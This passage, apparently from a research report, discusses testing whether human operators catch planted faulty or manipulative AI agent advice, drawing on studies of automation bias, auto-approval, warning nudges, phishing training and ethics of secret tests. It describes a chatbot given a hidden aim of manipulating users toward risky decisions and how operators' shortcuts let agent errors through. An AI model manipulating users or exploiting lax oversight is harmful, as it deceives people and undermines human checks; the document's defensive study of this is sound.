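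But a controlled task can also make oversight look better than it is. The developers had more code than they could read closely, so they took shortcuts. Some judged the agent's plan instead of its work, or took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Some skimmed summaries. When they didn't know a subject, they often trusted the agent, and one felt more confident if two agents gave similar answers. In an experiment, the researchers may remove the pressure that leads to these shortcuts, or plant a fault in the one place participants are sure to look.

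A larger study, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), gives some idea of how common these habits are. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. In the survey, 73.9% said they reviewed an agent's changes by hand, and 39.1% used another tool or agent to check its work. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully and 20.6% said they approved them by default. These answers are self-reported, and respondents may well have overstated how careful they were.

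Some users never see an agent's approval requests because they have turned on automatic approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that user review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the agent's actions had been approved automatically. A test that makes everyone answer each request would measure a check that these users weren't using.

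Testers should run the exercise in the operators' usual setting, with the tools, colleagues and later checks they normally rely on, and record which step, if any, stopped each planted case. If operators approve 30 of 100 planted payments and a colleague's routine check stops 20 of those, ten get through. The company needs to know both the 30 and the ten, because an attacker might find a way around the colleague's check.

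Even a realistic exercise shows only how one workplace operates. Twelve of the 17 developers in the interview study worked for the same technology company, and they mostly gave agents small tasks. They could also correct faulty code before anyone used it, whereas a payments desk may never recover the money it sends to a fraudster.

### Operators talk and agents change

A result starts to go out of date as soon as the exercise ends. Operators tell each other about the strange invoice, which makes similar invoices easier to detect, as the warnings in the Phish Scale do. Testers can check for this by giving the same invoice to different operators on different days. If 50% of the operators who see it on Monday catch it and 80% of those who see it on Friday do, the Friday group had probably heard about it. Monday's result is then a better guide to how the desk would handle an unfamiliar attack.

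People can also become less careful over time even if the system stays the same. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. A company that tests its operators in their first month with an agent may therefore overestimate how attentive they will be later.

Meanwhile, the vendor updates the agent. One developer in the oversight interviews described having a sense of what the agent gets wrong and what it gets right almost every time. An update can make this useful knowledge obsolete. For example, the old agent might often misread scanned amounts, while the new one never does but sometimes confuses two suppliers with similar names. Operators may keep checking the amounts, and they may not know that the agent has changed. Another developer said that a different team had set up the agent and probably chosen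 the model.

Changes to the screen can matter just as much. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers approved 55% of the malicious actions when they saw only a short description of each one, and 32.5% when they saw the user's instructions and a full list of the agent's steps. A vendor could make a similar change to what operators see by moving a panel to another tab.

The payments company should run the exercise again when any of these things happens:

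- The vendor replaces the model, or someone changes its instructions or the data it can read.
- The screen shows different evidence, or the agent starts writing its notes in another format.
- Operators get more invoices, less time, or less authority to hold a payment.
- The company starts approving some payments automatically.
- The rate at which operators overrule the agent changes sharply and nobody can explain it.
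- A real incident involves a kind of manipulation that the last exercise left out.
- A large part of the desk has left, or a year has passed since the last exercise.

After a small change to the agent's wording, a retest may need only a few new cases, while a new model requires the full exercise. Either way, a retest can detect only large changes. If each round has 100 planted cases and a design effect of 1.8, a difference in detection rates of less than about 17 percentage points between two rounds could be chance. This calculation assumes that each round tests different operators, so testing the same operators twice should detect somewhat smaller changes. A fall from 70% to 60% would still be hard to confirm, although it would matter a great deal to the company.

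### What a local result can support

A test at one site is good for finding weaknesses. Suppose 15 of the 20 operators approve a planted payment that the experts could easily detect. The 95% interval for this invoice runs from about 53% to 89%, but the company doesn't need a precise figure, because even at the lower end around half of the operators would release the money. The company may also find in the log that the operators who approved the payment never opened the supplier's record, which gives it something specific to fix. Catching every planted case is much weaker evidence, because the desk may have a weakness that no one thought to test.

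A local test can also compare two interfaces, if the difference between them is large enough. Both groups see the same mixture of cases under the same conditions, so many of the exercise's faults affect both results and partly cancel out. Hossain and colleagues found a difference of 22.5 points between the short description and the full list of steps, which is unlikely to be due to chance, even allowing for repeated decisions by the same people. The difference of about eight points between the list and the combined statement was too small for the study to confirm. The study would have needed roughly 450 independent malicious cases for each screen, instead of 120, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

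On the payments desk, every operator could use both interfaces, with different invoices and in a random order. Differences in how careful operators are would then affect the comparison less. The company should still count false alarms. In Hossain and colleagues' study, volunteers also approved slightly fewer legitimate actions with the combined statement, 103 of 120 compared with 105. Part of the statement's apparent advantage may therefore have come from people rejecting more actions in general.

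No local test can certify that operators will catch a given share of an unknown attacker's manipulations. A confidence interval applies only to more cases drawn from the same source as the test cases. Nobody can draw a random sample of future attacks, and a real attacker may be more skilled than the red team or choose a kind of fraud it never considered. Manipulation is also much rarer in normal work than in most exercises. Planting 10,000 invoices instead of 100 would make the interval much narrower but wouldn't fix either problem.

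The company could accurately report that its 20 operators caught 70 of 100 planted payments in October, and state which kinds of fraud the payments covered and which version of the agent was in use. It couldn't accurately shorten this to "our operators stop 70% of payment fraud".

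## Do these exercises improve detection, and what do they cost operators?

An exercise can measure how often operators catch manipulated advice, and it can also train them to catch more of it afterwards. Companies often hope to do both at once, but even a precise hit rate doesn't show whether the operators learned anything. After a debrief about the £18,000 invoice, the payments operators might compare account numbers carefully for a week and then stop. They might get better at spotting changed bank accounts but not duplicate invoices. Or they might start holding every invoice with a new account, including the genuine ones.

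To find out whether training worked, a company would have to retest operators weeks later, using new kinds of fault and plenty of sound advice, and compare them with untrained colleagues. None of the studies below did all of this with AI advice.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) shows why it matters that operators still accept sound advice. In the study, 46 doctors answered medical questions with and without a language model. Doctors who were right resisted the model's wrong advice 64.6% of the time, and doctors who were wrong adopted its correct advice 64.3% of the time. Overall, the model raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. A course that only taught these doctors to stick to their own answers would help them resist wrong advice, but they would also adopt correct advice less often and could easily end up less accurate than before.

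### Practice with feedback

In the most encouraging result, from the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants resolved nearly twice as many silent defects after seeing their first results. The second round used different tasks, so they were not just remembering the answers. But the study had no comparison group that did both rounds without feedback, and no follow-up test a month later.

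*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot exercise for second-year medical students. After a lecture on what AI can and can't do, 185 students worked through a case, ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. They also rated how much the AI had influenced them. Accuracy rose overall, mostly among students who had done badly at first. It improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for the other 94.

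Students whose accuracy changed, for better or worse, rated the AI as more influential than students whose accuracy stayed the same. They could apparently tell that the AI had influenced them, but not whether it had improved their answers. The pilot shows how AI access affected students' answers on one case, but not that the exercise made them better at catching bad advice, because it had no group that skipped the lecture and no later test. Hayden and colleagues suggest adding a teacher-led discussion. The before-and-after rankings would be useful there because they would show each student which diagnosis the chatbot had led them to adopt or drop.

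### Warnings on the screen

A company can also help operators without teaching them anything, by changing what they see. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 72 doctors already trained in using AI. Each doctor judged six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors added by the researchers. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw a "nudge", a design feature meant to influence people without restricting their choices. The nudge showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a coloured light for each recommendation.

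According to the trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three language models rated their confidence in each recommendation. A red light meant their average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy. Orange meant it was higher but below 100%, and green meant all three rated their confidence at 100%.

Doctors who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* found that planted errors lowered scores by 14 points, so the nudge may recover around half of the loss. This comparison is rough because the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT, and the true gain could be anywhere from trivial to large.

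The score combines the flawed recommendations with the sound ones, so it doesn't show whether the nudge also made doctors doubt good advice. If it did, the harm was smaller than the benefit. Each doctor did one session of about 75 minutes, which is too short to show whether people would still heed the lights after a year of daily use.

The lights also account for part of the gain. If a red light marks a flawed recommendation, the doctor only has to respond to a warning, which is easier than finding the flaw unaided. An attacker who wrote something plausible enough to pass the other models' checks might even get a green light. Where a check is simple, a warning may be the wrong remedy. If software on the payments desk can detect that two account numbers differ, the company could have it block the payment instead of showing a red light to someone with a hundred invoices to clear.

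*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested a more elaborate warning. Its 488 participants sought advice from a chatbot with a hidden and harmful aim, such as steering someone who asked about money towards high-risk decisions. For 238 of them, an interface called DISARM interrupted after the chatbot's third reply to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, DISARM labelled each manipulative reply as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Participants could click on a reply to see the manipulative phrase highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and its possible aim.

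Participants rated how true they thought a statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Those without DISARM moved 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, and those with it moved 3.3 points. DISARM had a smaller effect on participants' intention to act on the advice, which averaged 4.2 without it and 3.2 with it on a scale from 1 to 7.

The chatbot planned its tactic before writing each reply, and DISARM took its labels from that plan. A company facing a real attacker would not see the plan and would have to work from the text. When the researchers had a language model identify the tactics from the text alone, it hardly agreed with human annotators (kappa of 0.01 to 0.11), and the two annotators agreed only moderately with each other. The experiment also had no honest chatbot, so it could not show whether participants would have turned against sound advice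 after an unnecessary warning.

The experiment also had a downside. Participants rated their attitudes toward AI assistants in general before the conversation and again after learning how the chatbot had manipulated them.

| Statement about AI assistants (1 to 7) | Without DISARM | With DISARM |
|---|---|---|
| Give useful and competent advice | 5.26 → 5.04 | 5.22 → 4.84 |
| Have users' best interests in mind | 4.60 → 4.54 | 4.61 → 4.18 |
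| Are honest about what they are trying to do | 5.03 → 4.52 | 4.83 → 4.26 |
| I would act on their advice without double-checking | 3.29 → 2.99 | 3.47 → 3.07 |

Every average rating fell, and only the fall in "best interests" among people without DISARM was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers took the second ratings after telling everyone about the hidden aim, so the loss of trust could come from the conversation, the disclosure or both. Some of the loss may be healthy, since an operator who is less willing to act without double-checking is a better operator. But one who no longer believes the agent gives competent advice may hold up many genuine invoices. Telling these effects apart would require the false-alarm rate, which this study couldn't measure.

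### What staff learn from fake phishing emails

The closest large-scale precedent is the fake phishing email. An employee who clicks on the link typically lands on a page that explains the trick. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) evaluated this method with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health.

Over eight months in 2023, each employee received one fake email a month, and the researchers had ten different emails to compare. The organisation had randomly assigned employees to five groups of roughly 3,950. Anyone in the control group who clicked saw an ordinary error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw training, either a page of tips or an interactive set of questions, and the content was either general or specific to the email.

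Employees in the training groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often on average. The choice of email mattered far more, as these five examples show. The last column is a simple average of the four training groups.

| Subject of the email | Clicked, no training | Clicked, with training |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic or parking violation | 20.4% | 18.3% |
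| Dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

Almost every email was new to the person receiving it, so the trial mostly tested whether training carried over to new tricks, and it hardly did. Training cut clicks by about two thirds on a warning about a login problem, which is what many people imagine when they think of phishing. It barely reduced clicks on a message about vacation policy, which looked like ordinary office news.

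The gains from security training may not last either. Ho and colleagues cite earlier research in which employees' scores on security quizzes returned to their old level after four to five months, and one study in which the improvement disappeared within a month. They also found no significant link between how recently employees had completed the organisation's compulsory annual course and how often they clicked.

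The trial did not measure how employees treated genuine emails, so some of the 1.7 points could come from people ignoring more messages of every kind, including ones they needed to read. It also did not measure whether trained employees reported phishing faster. Faster reporting could matter more than the click rate if one early report lets the security team delete the email from everyone's inbox.

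The result is weak partly because few people read the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of sessions. Those who had completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of clicking again than those who had left one unfinished. That may mean the questions taught them something, or that conscientious people are more likely both to finish the training and to avoid clicking. Employees who completed several static pages were more likely to click later, but they had to click on several fake emails to see that many pages.

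The method also misses many of the people who need it. In a typical month only about 10% of employees clicked, so the other 90% learned nothing from it, yet 56% had clicked at least once by the end of the eight months. The company should debrief everyone on the payments desk, because an operator who caught this month's planted invoice could easily miss the next one.

### Wariness of strangers and wariness of a tool

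The phishing evidence applies to agents in some ways. Both kinds of exercise hide a few bad items among a lot of routine work and test people whose main concern is getting that work done. In both, the difficulty of the case can outweigh any effect of training.

But phishing emails come from strangers, and people can easily be suspicious of unexpected messages while doing the rest of their job. Relying on an agent while staying suspicious of it is much harder, because the employer supplied the agent, told people to use it, and probably bought it to save the time that checking its advice takes. An employee can also ignore a doubtful email, usually without harm, but the payments operator has to release or hold every invoice, so too much suspicion would quickly cause late payments.

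An exercise with planted advice may make staff trust the tool less, even though it is right nearly all the time. They may also trust their employer less for using the tool to deceive them. A phishing exercise may make staff distrust unexpected emails, but that does no harm.

The payments desk is also a better place to train people. A hospital can't easily talk with 20,000 employees, but 20 operators can spend half an hour looking at the two account numbers together. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that individual instruction from a live teacher might work much better than the web pages they tested, although it would have to be affordable. The weak phishing result is therefore stronger evidence against a brief pop-up after a mistake than against a proper debrief.

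Ho and colleagues suggest that an organisation with limited money may do better to spend it on technical defences, such as password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website. The equivalent for the payments desk would be a rule in the banking system that blocks payments to any account the supplier hasn't confirmed.

### Secrecy and consent

Consent usually means telling people what will happen and letting them refuse. In an operator test, a full explanation would spoil the measurement, because people look harder when they expect a trick. In the study by Evans and colleagues, for instance, radiologists missed far fewer cancers in a session they knew was a test, though cancers were also more common in it. This is the main argument for secrecy, and a strong one. Operators who know the date of an exercise will check every account number that day, and the company will learn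 only how well the desk performs when it expects a test.

There are moral and practical arguments for announcing the tests. Employees can't easily refuse what their employer asks, so the employer should at least say what kind of testing the job involves. Staff who discover a secret exercise may feel tricked and cooperate less with the next one. The announcement itself may also help. Ho and colleagues describe a study by Lain and others in which emails that only warned employees about the consequences of failing future phishing tests worked as well as training.

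Employees at UC San Diego Health knew that phishing tests took place but not when. If tests continue all year, this arrangement also solves much of the measurement problem, because operators always know that a test is possible and so are as alert during one as they normally are. The payments company should likewise announce the programme and roughly how often tests occur, but keep the dates and the test invoices secret. If it announces the tests, runs them for a month and then stops, it will have measured operators when they were more alert than they will be afterwards. It should also tell operators to treat every suspicious invoice as a real fraud attempt, or someone may mistake an actual fraud for a test and delay reporting it.

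Researchers are also expected to publish their plans in advance, which can alert participants to the manipulation. The nudge trial's public registration stated that half of the recommendations would contain deliberate errors, while still listing the trial as not yet enrolling. Any doctor who looked it up before taking part would have known to expect the errors.

An organisation's permission doesn't mean its employees have consented. At UC San Diego Health, the security, legal and research compliance teams approved the project. The university's ethics board decided that the outside researchers' analysis did not count as research on human subjects, because the data already existed and was anonymous. Ho and colleagues argue that their analysis added little risk to a practice that was already routine. That is reasonable for the analysis, but it doesn't settle whether the practice was fair to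 the employees it tested. Ho and colleagues do not mention any way for employees to opt out.

### Scores, discipline and blame

Managers will be tempted to use the results to judge who is good at the job. UC San Diego Health assured employees that their phishing results would not affect their employment. Airports, by contrast, require baggage screeners with low scores on fictional threats to retrain, but they give each screener far more test images than a payments desk could supply.

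With few cases, individual scores are mostly luck. If 20 equally skilled operators each have a 70% chance of catching any planted invoice, and each gets five, about three will catch two or fewer and about three will catch all five. A manager who warned the bottom three and praised the top three would be responding only to luck.

Repeated testing is harder on operators if the company counts their failures. In the phishing trial, 9.8% of employees clicked on at least three of the fake emails. A "three strikes" rule would have referred more than 1,900 people to a manager within eight months. That number would have depended heavily on whether the organisation chose the email about vacation policy or the one about logins.

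Discipline could also weaken the safeguard that the exercise is meant to test. An operator who has second thoughts after releasing a payment should phone the bank at once, while the money may still be recoverable. If missing a fraud leads to a disciplinary warning, that operator has a reason to stay silent.

Some misses are not the operator's fault. Most people will approve a payment if the supplier's record is three screens away or the agent's note hides a change of account. Even a case that passes the detectability check may be too hard for an ordinary operator in the time available. It helps to review the invoice before judging the operator. If 15 of 20 operators miss the same case, the company should change the screen or the workload. A private conversation makes sense when one operator misses cases that almost everyone else catches, starting with what the operator saw.

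Telling people they are responsible might make them more careful or only more anxious. ISRCTN's *How different ways of assigning responsibility affect doctors when using artificial intelligence* describes a four-group trial on this question. Doctors make diagnoses with AI after reading different statements about who is responsible for the result. One group reads that the doctor and the AI share responsibility equally, while a control group reads no statement. The session lasts about ten minutes with no follow-up, so even a clear result wouldn't show how people respond to months of being held responsible.

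### Planted advice among real work

The doctors in the nudge trial judged written cases, so a wrong answer could not hurt a patient, but an exercise run during live work can do harm. A block can stop a planted payment from leaving the bank, but the exercise still takes operators' time and attention. If an operator spends ten minutes on the phone about an invented invoice at a quarter to five, a real invoice may miss the payment cut-off. If the call goes to a real supplier, the supplier may worry about fraud that never happened.

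In a hospital, the same ten minutes could be taken from the care of someone who is ill. Planting a false recommendation about a real patient is hard to justify, even with a block in place, because a colleague might read it before anyone corrects it. Using fictitious patients, as in the study by Evans and colleagues, avoids that danger, but 100 additional mammograms still take time to read.

The exercises can also harm the people tested. Ho and colleagues cite research in which phishing simulations increased employees' stress, lowered their confidence in their abilities and tired them with too many warnings. In other studies, employees who agreed to interviews mostly liked the exercises and said they helped them stay alert and learn, though employees who minded the exercises less may have been more willing to be interviewed.

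### Debriefing and withdrawal

Published studies differ widely in what they tell participants afterwards. In the laptop-chatbot study, participants learned the correct advice and could withdraw their data. Smith and colleagues debriefed people in two stages. They first revealed the chatbot's manipulative tactics and its goal, and asked participants to rate its advice again. Then they explained the purpose of the study. The two stages were useful for research because people without DISARM rated the advice much lower once they knew about the manipulation.

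UC San Diego Health held no debrief beyond the training page. Employees in the control group who clicked on a fake email saw only an error message, so some may never have learned that they had failed a test. This preserved the comparison between trained and untrained employees, but it also withheld training from people whose clicks suggested they might need it. A company with a control group could give those employees the same training after the trial.

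The loss of trust in the DISARM experiment suggests that operators who have just seen five false notes from the agent may remember it as unreliable. In the debrief, the testers should therefore also tell them how often the agent's real recommendations are right and that people wrote the false ones. The testers could also mention how many colleagues missed the same invoice, which would probably relieve anyone who thought they were the only one.

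Letting operators withdraw their data is fair, but it can distort the result, because those who did badly have the most reason to withdraw. Suppose 20 operators each receive five planted invoices and together catch 70 of the 100. If the four weakest, who caught one each, withdraw, the hit rate rises from 70% to 82.5%. The company should at least report how many people withdrew. It could also tell operators in advance that they can have their names and individual results deleted, but that it will keep the desk's overall count, which identifies nobody.
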